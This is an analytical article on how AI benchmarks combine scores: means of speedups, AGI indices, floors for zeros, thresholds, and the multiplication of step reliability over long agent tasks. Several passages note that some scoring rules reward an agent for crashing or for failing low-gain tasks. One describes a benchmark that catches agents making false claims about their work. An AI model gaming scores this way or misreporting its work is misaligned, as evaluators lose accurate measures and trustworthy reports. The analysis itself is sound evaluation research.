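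Others doubted that any unweighted mean of speedups was fair. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) describes one program that takes three days and becomes 1.05 times as fast, and another that takes three seconds and becomes three times as fast. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is about 2, the geometric 1.77 and the harmonic 1.56, but anyone running both programs gets a speedup of 1.05. The paper also objects that multiplying speedups makes sense for successive improvements to one program, but not for improvements to different programs. The first objection is about weights, since a harmonic mean weighted by the original running times gives exactly 1.05. The second is fair if the geometric mean is meant to be an actual speedup, but has less force if it is only a typical ratio, as it is for Mashey.

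Eeckhout's 2024 paper *R.I.P. geomean speedup* recommends a harmonic mean speedup based on equal work or equal time. The equal-time version follows from the weighted harmonic mean in Amdahl's law. If the baseline spends equal time on every task, the weights are equal and the overall speedup is the plain harmonic mean of the tasks' speedups. Unlike the geometric mean, this is the actual speedup on a workload the tester can describe.

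Nematallah replies that it implicitly assumes that all the programs run one after another, whereas a suite's programs are independent. The equal-time version also brings back the reversal. Y's speedups over X are 0.5 and 2, and X's speedups over Y are 2 and 0.5. Both pairs have a harmonic mean of 0.8, so each agent appears slower than the other. The harmonic mean is therefore best when one baseline has a special status, such as the system that a firm is about to replace, and the tester never needs to reverse the comparison.

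### Relative forecast errors

Smith's remedy requires quantities with a meaningful total, such as minutes or dollars. Adding an error in forecasting electricity demand to an error in forecasting shop sales doesn't give a total that a user cares about. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *fev-bench*, which has 100 forecasting tasks from seven domains. They divide each model's error on a task by the error of Seasonal Naive, a simple method that repeats the values from the previous season, and take the geometric mean of the 100 ratios. The "skill score" is one minus this mean, so a geometric mean of 0.7 gives a skill score of 30 per cent.

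Shchur and colleagues give three reasons for using the geometric mean. It is less sensitive to outliers than the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking, and an error half the baseline's on one task cancels an error twice the baseline's on another. They also limit every ratio to between 0.01 and 100 before averaging. A model that matched the baseline on 99 tasks but hit the upper limit on the hundredth would have a geometric mean of 1.05 and an arithmetic mean of 1.99. An error of zero on one of the 100 tasks can lower the geometric mean by at most 4.5 per cent. However, if any ratio falls outside the limits, the choice of baseline can affect the ranking.

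If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's error, so its ratio is 1. A model that would have made twice the baseline's error therefore scores better by crashing than by finishing. Replacing one 2 with a 1 among 100 ratios lowers the geometric mean by only 0.7 per cent, but a model that often crashed on its hardest tasks would gain noticeably. Shchur and colleagues also report how often each model beats another randomly chosen model. Extreme ratios can't distort this win rate, because it ignores the size of each win, but it changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark.

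### How one weak baseline can dominate an average

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic mean instead. For each of seven tasks, the benchmark gives a coding agent a simple machine-learning program, one graphics processor and 40 to 120 minutes to produce a better model. The overall score is the mean of the seven improvements, each expressed as a fraction of the original program's score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score, +0.302. Its results, averaged over five runs per task, are as follows.

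| Task | Baseline | Opus 4.7 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 39% |
| Image classification | 0.343 | 0.690 | 101% |
| Image segmentation | 0.660 | 0.807 | 22% |
| Molecule classification | 0.706 | 0.775 | 10% |
| Forest cover prediction | 0.806 | 0.970 | 20% |
| Time-series forecasting (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 2% |
| News classification | 0.793 | 0.921 | 16% |

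Image classification supplies 48 per cent of the total, more than three times its equal share. The organisers' baseline program was weak on this task, and all seven agents improved on it by at least 64 per cent. On time-series forecasting, the baseline was already close to the best published result, and no agent gained more than about 2 per cent. The score therefore gives the most influence to the task where the baseline left the most room for improvement.

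This affects which agent comes second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by 0.293 to 0.287, but without image classification GPT 5.5 would lead by 0.179 to 0.177. GPT 5.5 would also lead, by 1.290 to 1.287, if the evaluator converted the seven results into improvement factors and took their geometric mean. None of these gaps is large enough to show which agent is better. GPT 5.5's accuracy on image classification alone had a standard deviation of five percentage points over its five runs. Opus 4.7 stays first by either method.

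The formula that Kampa and colleagues use also treats gains in accuracy and reductions in loss differently. Doubling an accuracy counts as an improvement of 100 per cent, while halving a loss counts as only 50 per cent, and no reduction in loss can count for more than 100 per cent. A geometric mean of improvement factors would count both the doubling and the halving as a factor of 2.

With a geometric mean, the evaluator still has to decide whether to measure accuracy or error. Opus 4.7 cut the error rate on forest cover from 19.4 per cent to 3.0, a fall of 85 per cent, and on image classification from 65.7 per cent to 31.0, a fall of 53 per cent. Measured by errors, forest cover improved more. Changing the unit or baseline doesn't affect the geometric mean, but replacing accuracy with one minus accuracy can change the result.

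### Speedups of code written by agents

Benchmarks that measure how fast an agent's code runs mostly use geometric means, but they differ in how they treat failures. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed four models' repairs to real software and compared them with the developers' own repairs. They note that several related studies use the harmonic mean because those studies measure speedups against a fixed expert solution. They chose the geometric mean because the developers' repair in their study isn't necessarily the fastest and they also compare the models with one another, so no source of repairs is the natural baseline.

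A repair that fails its tests has no meaningful speed, so Peng and colleagues compared all four models on the 211 cases that every model solved. GPT 5.6's repairs needed 98.9 per cent as many processor instructions as the developers' repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99.1, Claude Opus 5's 99.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max's 100.7. Claude Opus 5 solved the most issues, 87 per cent, but ranked third on speed. Using only shared successes makes the speed comparison fair, but it gives a model no credit for cases that only it solved.

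The problem is more serious for GPU kernels, the small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics processors, because models often write incorrect ones. Suppose agent P makes half of its kernels four times as fast as the baseline and fails on the rest, while agent Q makes all of its kernels 1.8 times as fast.

| Scoring rule | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over each agent's correct kernels | 4.0 | 1.8 |
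| Geometric mean, with failures counted as 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Harmonic mean, with failures counted as 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of tasks correct and faster than the baseline | 50% | 100% |
| Share of tasks correct and more than twice as fast | 50% | 0% |

*KernelGenBench* (2026) uses the first rule. It takes a geometric mean over the test cases for each operation and then over the operations that pass verification, so that a halving and a doubling of speed cancel. An agent can raise this score by failing tasks where it would have achieved only a small speedup. *D2K-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the geometric mean over its 26 tasks only for models that got every task right, and uses a separate performance score to compare all models.

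*KernelBand* (2025) counts a failed kernel as a speedup of 1.0, on the grounds that the user will go back to the old one. It does the same for correct kernels that are slower than the baseline. This can change the results a great deal. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 46.6 per cent of correct kernels were slower than the standard PyTorch version, and the median speedup was 1.0008. If an agent writes two correct kernels with speedups of 0.5 and 2, their geometric mean is 1.0, but it rises to 1.41 if the slow one counts as 1.0. The higher figure is right for a user who times every kernel and keeps the old version whenever it is faster, but it overstates the speedup for a user who installs any kernel that passes the tests.

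*KernelBench* (2025) reports fast_p instead of an average speedup. This is the share of all tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. A failure counts as zero, and an enormous speedup counts no more than any other success. The drawback is that the ranking of agents can depend on p. Agent Q scores 100 per cent to the other agent's 50 at p = 1, but zero to the other agent's 50 at p = 2, so a single value of p is of little use for comparing agents with different speedup profiles.

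Within a task, *KernelBand* follows Smith's advice. It times each kernel on ten or more input sizes and divides the baseline's total time by the new kernel's total time, so the slowest inputs count the most. It also drops one task from its benchmark because a trivial simplification produced artificially high speedups, as Iqbal and John did with the quantum simulation.

Speedups depend on the hardware, whichever mean is used to average them. When *KernelBenchX* ran the same kernels on several graphics processors, a kernel's highest speedup was typically 2.15 times its lowest, and in the worst case 21.4 times. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch was 18 per cent on Nvidia's A100 and 76 per cent on the L20.

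## Combining scores on different abilities into one index

Speedups on different tasks all measure speed, but an index of ability often combines scores for quite different things, such as memory, reasoning and honesty, which don't add up to a total the way minutes do. Whoever builds the index has to decide how far a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another, which is called compensability. Using a plain arithmetic average is also a choice about compensability, because it lets a point gained on one ability fully offset a point lost on any other.

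### What one more point is worth

An exchange rate between components gives compensability a number. Take the geometric mean G of n scores. Its logarithm is (log x₁ + … + log xₙ)/n, so a small increase in x_j raises log G by 1/(n·x_j) per point, and raises G itself by G/(n·x_j) per point. Under the arithmetic mean, every point is worth 1/n. For any power mean, the same differentiation gives

gain per point of x_j = (1/n) × (M_p / x_j)^(1−p)

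The exchange rate between two components is the ratio of their gains, so one point of x_j is worth (x_k / x_j)^(1−p) points of x_k. The same rates apply when a trainer multiplies several reward signals.

Take the uneven video from the *VAHBench* example, which scores 1 for specification, 0.75 for consistency and 0.05 for plausibility. Its points have very different values under different means:

| Mean | Uneven video's score | Worth of a point of specification (at 1) | Consistency (at 0.75) | Plausibility (at 0.05) |
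|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.600 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric | 0.335 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 2.23 |
| Harmonic | 0.134 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 2.41 |
| Minimum | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A one-point gain in plausibility has the same effect on the arithmetic mean as a one-point gain in specification, but 20 times the effect on the geometric mean and 400 times the effect on the harmonic mean. A developer who wants to raise the geometric mean should be willing to put up to 15 times as much effort into gaining a point of plausibility as into gaining a point of consistency.

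These rates apply only above the floor, the small positive value that replaces a zero. *VAHBench* sets its floor at 0.05, which is also the uneven video's plausibility. Raising an otherwise identical video's plausibility from 0 to 0.05 would therefore leave its score at 0.335.

### The AGI score and Fourati's index

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI with roughly human breadth of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains, following Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of human test results. Each domain is worth 10 of the 100 points, so the AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain percentages. The scores below, for two OpenAI models that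 have since been superseded, are percentages of each domain's points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 50 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
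| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI score | 27 | 58 |

Hendrycks and colleagues have lowered GPT-5's score from 58 to 57 by taking one point off working memory. The calculations below use 58, the figure their critics used, because the change hardly affects the results.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still earns 9 points, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Changing the weights would help only partly. If storage carried half the weight, a system without it could still score 50, and a higher speed score would still make up for lower scores on other abilities at a fixed rate.

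Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the mean instead. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that an arithmetic mean lets excellence in some domains hide a complete failure in others. Fourati rejects the minimum for the same reason as *VAHBench*. Rather than pick one exponent, Fourati calculates the power mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

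index = ½ × (area under the curve of M_p from p = −1 to p = 1)

| | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Fourati's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

On the arithmetic mean GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, and on Fourati's index it is less than a quarter of the way.

### How much the floor decides

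GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Its reported score is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶, or one millionth of full marks. As fractions, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to 0.00907, and the tenth root of 0.00907 × 10⁻⁶ is 0.157. (Fourati's formula applies this floor to scores out of 100, which would give 9.9. Getting the published 16 requires applying it to scores out of 1.) Raising the floor to 1 per cent would raise GPT-5's score from 16 to 39, because the tenth root of 0.00907 × 0.01 is 0.394.

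| Value in place of zero | GPT-4's geometric mean | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 7.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 15.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 | 31.3 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 46.3 |

GPT-5's score is 67 times GPT-4's with the floor at 10⁻⁶ and about four times with the floor at 1 per cent. Averaging over exponents reduces the effect of the floor but does not remove it. Raising the floor to 1 per cent increases Fourati's index from 24 to about 36 for GPT-5 and from 7 to about 12 for GPT-4. At the original floor, the negative exponents make up half the range but contribute less than 1 of GPT-5's 24 points, because one near-zero domain brings all those means close to zero.

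The test results can't justify a floor as low as 10⁻⁶. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, ten to a domain, so the smallest score above zero is 10 per cent of a domain. A model that scores zero could have a hundredth of an adult's ability or a millionth, and the geometric mean depends heavily on which value replaces the zero.

Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0 to 30 per cent. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61 and the geometric mean from 16 to 55, and Fourati concludes that modest gains in the weakest domains can greatly improve coherence. But 60 per cent of the geometric mean's gain comes from raising storage from 10⁻⁶ to 1 per cent, an improvement a user would hardly notice.

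The same problem appears inside the domains. GPT-5 earns 70 per cent on reasoning but scores zero on one of the five parts, a card-sorting test worth one point out of the total of 100. Fourati calculates a weighted geometric mean of 19 per cent for the domain and takes the drop from 70 as a sign that the published score is inflated. With a 1 per cent floor, the weighted mean is 48. With geometric means at both levels and no floor, failing this one test would reduce the entire AGI score to zero.

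Low scores can cause problems for the geometric mean even when they aren't zero. Fourati also applies the method to 17 public benchmarks, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5. Their geometric means are 39.7 and 42.3, which reverses their order. On one very hard mathematics contest, the two models score 1.0 and 1.6. That 0.6-point gap affects the geometric mean as much as a gap between 50 and 80 would, though one or two lucky answers could produce it.

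A zero can also be an artefact of scaling. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, score 39 organisations on how economically they use AI models, with two measures of how well they reuse stored context and one of how much they rely on expensive models. They rescale each measure so that the best organisation gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and use a floor of 10⁻⁹ for the geometric mean. An organisation that is best on two measures and worst on the third therefore gets a geometric mean of 0.001, lower than that of an organisation that scores 0.01 on all three. But the zero means only that no one else in the sample did worse. If the third measure is a rate of context reuse that ranges from 70 to 99 per cent across the sample, the organisation with 70 per cent gets zero. When a new organisation joins with 60 per cent, the old one's rescaled score becomes 0.26 and its geometric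 mean rises from 0.001 to 0.64.

Wong and colleagues report both means and regard neither as inherently better. They treat a large gap between the two means as a sign that an organisation is relying on its strengths to cover a weak measure. This is sensible as long as the weak score is not just the lowest in the sample. Their main method instead gives each organisation the weights that favour it most. In its standard form, seven of the 39 organisations get a perfect score, several of them by putting almost all the weight on one measure.

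### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati offers evidence for the index from other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 score about 18 and 10 per cent, closer to GPT-5's index of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scores about 6 per cent on another hard reasoning benchmark, and its index is 7.

This is weak support because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 also tests only one kind of reasoning, so a low score is little evidence about balance between ten domains. In Fourati's own table of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's scores range from 1.0 to 94.0, so almost any index value will be close to one of them. Someone defending 58 could cite the model's 61.6 on a test with long documents. The match also depends on the floor, since an index of 36 would be twice the better ARC-AGI-2 result.

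A fair test would compare how well Fourati's index and the arithmetic mean predict many models' success on jobs that need several abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone are not enough, because both measures rank GPT-5 higher.

### Abilities needed together or used separately

Many jobs need several abilities at once, which is a reason to limit how far a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. An agent running a month-long project has to reason about what it finds and remember it the next week, and being better at arithmetic won't help it remember. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with an AGI score of 90 but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. That system's geometric mean would be 63 if its zero for memory storage were replaced with a floor of 1 per cent, 25 with a floor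 of 10⁻⁶, and zero with no floor.

Fourati also appeals to the finding that people who do well on one mental ability tend to do well on others. This is less persuasive, because an evaluator can't use a correlation between abilities among humans to work out how an AI model's very uneven abilities combine in a job.

But many users need only one ability at a time. A firm that wants documents translated loses nothing if the agent can't recognise musical rhythms, and it can send its audio work to another agent. Some weaknesses have workarounds. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to work from, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness, since long texts are expensive to process and fail on tasks that build up weeks of context.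 However, a long text may provide enough memory for a job that takes an hour.

The ten domains also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics needs reasoning, and that following a film needs sight, hearing and working memory. Weak working memory can therefore lower several scores, and a geometric mean adds a further penalty for the low working-memory score itself.

An evaluator who knows the mix of jobs doesn't have to choose an exponent in the abstract. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time at reasoning and 10 per cent at recall, while another succeeds 45 per cent of the time at each. A share s of jobs needs both abilities, and success at one is independent of success at the other. The remaining jobs are split equally between those that need only reasoning and those that need only recall.

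uneven agent's success rate = 0.09s + 0.50(1 − s)

even agent's success rate = 0.2025s + 0.45(1 − s)

The uneven agent is better if fewer than 31 per cent of jobs need both abilities, and the even agent is better if more do. This share, s, is hard to estimate, but someone can investigate it by looking at a sample of jobs. The right exponent for "general intelligence" is much harder to investigate.

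### The precedent of the Human Development Index

Economists debated whether to combine scores with an arithmetic or a geometric mean for countries before anyone did for AI models. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. It used an arithmetic mean of the three rescaled components until the 2010 *Human Development Report* switched to a geometric mean. The report gave two main reasons. Good results in one dimension would no longer fully make up for bad results in another, and a 1% fall in any component would have the same effect on the index.

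Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised the change in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He accepted that compensation should have limits, but calculated that the new formula implied a far lower value for a year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore still raise its HDI with a little economic growth.

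The marginal values derived above show why. The HDI measures income on a logarithmic scale. With the limits that the programme has used since 2014 (20 to 85 years of life and 100 to 75,000 dollars of income per person), the extra yearly income that offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy, for small changes, is

- geometric mean: y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)
- arithmetic mean: y × ln(750) / 65

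where y is income and L is life expectancy. In a country with an income of 50,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80, the two means give about 5,200 and 5,100 dollars. With an income of 500 dollars and a life expectancy of 55, they give 23 and 51. The logarithm of income already makes a year of life "cheap" in poor countries, and the geometric mean more than halves its price again, because a score close to its lower limit makes each extra dollar count for more. Where that limit lies is a choice, as it was for Fourati's floor.

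Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities and that its exchange rates are not prices for human life. This answers the moral objection better than the practical one, because a government trying to raise its HDI still faces those rates, just as a developer faces the rates in a benchmark. Anyone who publishes an index can at least calculate how much a one-point gain in each component raises it and check whether the implied exchange rates are acceptable.

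### Minimum thresholds and separate reporting

Letting high scores offset low ones is hardest to defend for components related to safety. In the June 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks AI models, gave a weight of 4 per cent to a score for not making up answers and 16 per cent to Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A model could therefore fall from 100 to 0 on the first score and offset this loss by gaining 25 points on Terminal-Bench.

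A geometric mean doesn't reliably prevent this. An agent that scores 1 per cent on one component and 100 on the rest has a geometric mean of 40 with five components, 63 with ten and 79 with twenty, so adding components weakens the penalty for a low score. The geometric mean is also insensitive to differences near the top of the scale, where safety scores need to be. If one agent leaks private data in 1 per cent of runs and another in 0.1 per cent, the first causes ten times as many leaks. But if they score 99 and 99.9 per cent on safety and match each other on nine other components, their geometric means differ by less than a tenth of one per cent.

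A minimum threshold prevents high scores on other components from making up for a score below a chosen level. The evaluator sets a pass mark for each critical component, rejects any agent that misses one, and ranks the rest by whichever average suits the work. Applying a pass mark reliably can take many trials. Suppose the pass mark allows an agent to cause harm in at most 1 per cent of test runs. In 100 runs, an agent with a true rate of 2 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has a 9 per cent chance of failing. With 1,000 runs, both errors fall to between 1 and 2 per cent. Thresholds also give developers no credit for improving a component that already passes.

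A cap is less abrupt. *VAHBench* multiplies its other factors by completeness, a score for how much of the requested footage an agent delivered, so the total cannot exceed completeness. If completeness is 0.1 and the other factors combine to 0.8, the total is 8 out of 100. A geometric mean of the two would give 28 and an arithmetic mean 45. In the benchmark's tests, OpenAI's Codex produced better video than Anthropic's Claude Code, with an average quality of 0.62 against 0.51, but its average completeness was only 0.14, compared with 0.81 for Claude Code. Codex's average total was 8.5 and Claude Code's was 47.9.

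The treatment of honesty in *VAHBench* shows why some components should also be reported separately. The benchmark checks an agent's claims about its work against the saved files and takes the lowest result, so one proven false claim reduces honesty to zero however many true claims the agent makes. It then averages honesty with reliability, the share of production tasks that succeeded, and gives this average a weight of a quarter in the factor that multiplies completeness. If an agent with a reliability of 0.8 falls from full honesty to none, its total drops by only 18 per cent. *VAHBench* therefore keeps the honesty score and a warning flag separate from the total. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing a model's scores in all ten domains alongside its AGI score, so that a buyer who needs long-term memory can see the zero in that domain.

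## Multiplying the reliability of steps in a long task

In some jobs every step has to succeed, so an agent's chance of completing the job is the product of its success rates on the steps. For example, an agent that moves a company's database has to back up the data, convert it, load it and redirect the programs that use it. If the conversion fails, the move fails, however well the agent did the backup.

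### How success falls with length

Suppose a job has N necessary steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, whatever happened on the others. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through all of them with probability

success rate = p^N

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set p^N = s and take logarithms of both sides:

N = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

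| Success per step | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 10% success | Success on a 500-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 | 61% |
| 0.9999 | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 | 95% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the half-success length, which is the number of steps at which success falls to 50 per cent. When the error rate per step is small, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Going from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy per step doubles the length from 34 steps to 69, while going from 80 to 81 per cent raises it only from 3.1 to 3.3. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that progress on short tests can slow while the length of task a model can finish grows rapidly. At high accuracy, each doubling of length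 needs about half the gain in step accuracy that the previous doubling needed.

An arithmetic mean of step scores can make agents look similar when they finish very different shares of long jobs. It puts the first two agents in the table at 99.0 and 99.9, although one finishes fewer than 1 per cent of 500-step jobs and the other finishes 61 per cent. The mean also doesn't reflect how errors are distributed among the steps. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of ten steps finishes 35 per cent of jobs, while an agent that never fails at nine steps and always fails at the tenth finishes none, yet both average 90. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem, because for a given job it ranks agents in the same order as the product of their step success rates.

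### Which runs the step rates come from

Multiplying doesn't strictly require independent steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the exact version. Let λ_t be the hazard rate at step t, meaning the chance that the step fails in runs where every earlier step succeeded. Then

success rate = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

This holds no matter how the errors are related. The product is wrong when an evaluator uses step rates measured another way, such as by averaging over all runs or testing each step in isolation.

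Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show how much a step's success rate can depend on what came before it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the facts and the whole plan, so it only had to execute. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

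To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, but smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so the length of the text alone lowered their accuracy. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy in both large and small models, and more wrong answers lowered it further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show it, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

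If one error ruins the job, as the p^N model assumes, self-conditioning doesn't lower the success rate, because it only affects steps after the first error. It does lower the average step accuracy, so using that average as p makes the model underestimate the success rate. Suppose an agent is right 99 per cent of the time until its first error and 50 per cent of the time afterwards. It completes 37 per cent of 100-step jobs. Its average accuracy over all those steps is 81 per cent, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.81^100, or less than one in a billion.

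The same distinction may resolve a puzzle in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task. Success fell geometrically with length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which suggests a constant failure rate. Yet average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, from which agents rarely recovered. The hazard rate in runs with no errors so far could still have been constant.

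In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 could do sums of up to 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy when allowed to reason first. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet could do up to 432 under the same conditions. If the formula applies, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900, for average step scores of 99.99 and 99.95 per cent.

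### What happens on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in a total of 23,392 runs. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. The table gives success rates with a standard agent loop. The last column is the short-task rate raised to the fourth power, the geometric prediction if a long task has four times as many steps as a short one.

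| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Prediction for 30–120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 59.6 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 52.5 | 62.6 | 55.6 | 29.5 |
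| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than geometrically. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2 against a prediction of 33.0, and Mistral Nemo, which scored 12.1 on medium tasks, where doubling the steps predicts 28.6. But the evidence across all ten models is mixed, with six below the prediction on medium tasks and eight above it on long tasks. The factor of four is also a guess. A long software task takes an agent 15 to 25 tool calls, but some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take only four to eight. Average success is slightly higher on the longest tasks than on the next longest, which is hard to explain if success is a simple function of how long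 a task takes a person.

They attribute the faster decline to positive correlation between errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But positive correlation would make the decline slower. Suppose each of 100 steps fails in 1 per cent of runs. If the failures are independent, 37 per cent of runs succeed. If they all occur in the same runs, 99 per cent succeed. A bound in their appendix would put success in the second case close to zero. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) correctly states that when failures cluster in bad sessions, the success rate of a chain of steps can exceed the product of the average step success rates.

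A shortfall on longer tasks must have another cause, such as harder steps or a growing history to keep track of. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As they made tasks longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints came to dominate the failures. If agents fail long tasks for different reasons than short ones, one value of p is unlikely to fit both.

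A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain scores above the prediction but not scores below it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9 per cent of steps in easy tasks and 90 per cent in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average step rate is about 95 per cent, which predicts 35 per cent success over 20 steps. But it completes 98 per cent of the easy tasks and 12 per cent of the hard ones, or 55 per cent overall. This is another case of Jensen's inequality, because the graph of the 20th power curves upwards. As tasks get longer, the agent completes fewer of the hard ones, and easy tasks make up more of its successes.

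Mittal's projections probably contain such a mixture. The average step reliability was 0.61, which to the eighth power is 2 per cent, but Mittal projects 42 per cent success at eight steps and 24 per cent at a hundred. This would make sense if Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. The projections would then reflect the share of tasks that some models almost never fail, and would be a poor guide to how a particular agent would perform on a particular job.

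*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this multiplication more directly. In simulated web services, agents attempted chains of up to 20 subtasks, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, and also attempted each subtask alone. Across 19 models, success was 92.9 per cent on single subtasks and 74.4 per cent on chains of 20. Multiplying the single-subtask rates gives a prediction of 41.4 per cent for those chains. These chain figures leave out two services whose 20-subtask chains no model passed. Including them lowers success on the 20-subtask chains to 61 per cent. The paper calculates the prediction separately for each model and service, so a mixture of strong and weak models can't account for the gap.

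Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the job depends on, so the effective N is smaller than 20. The observed rate is about what the product would give for seven subtasks. Wan and colleagues also think that a model which handles the early subtasks in a service tends to handle the later ones, a positive correlation that would raise the success rate above the product. They don't separate the two effects. In 77 per cent of the failures, the agent had done the work correctly and then delivered a faulty final answer, so most failures came at the end of the chain rather than being spread along it.

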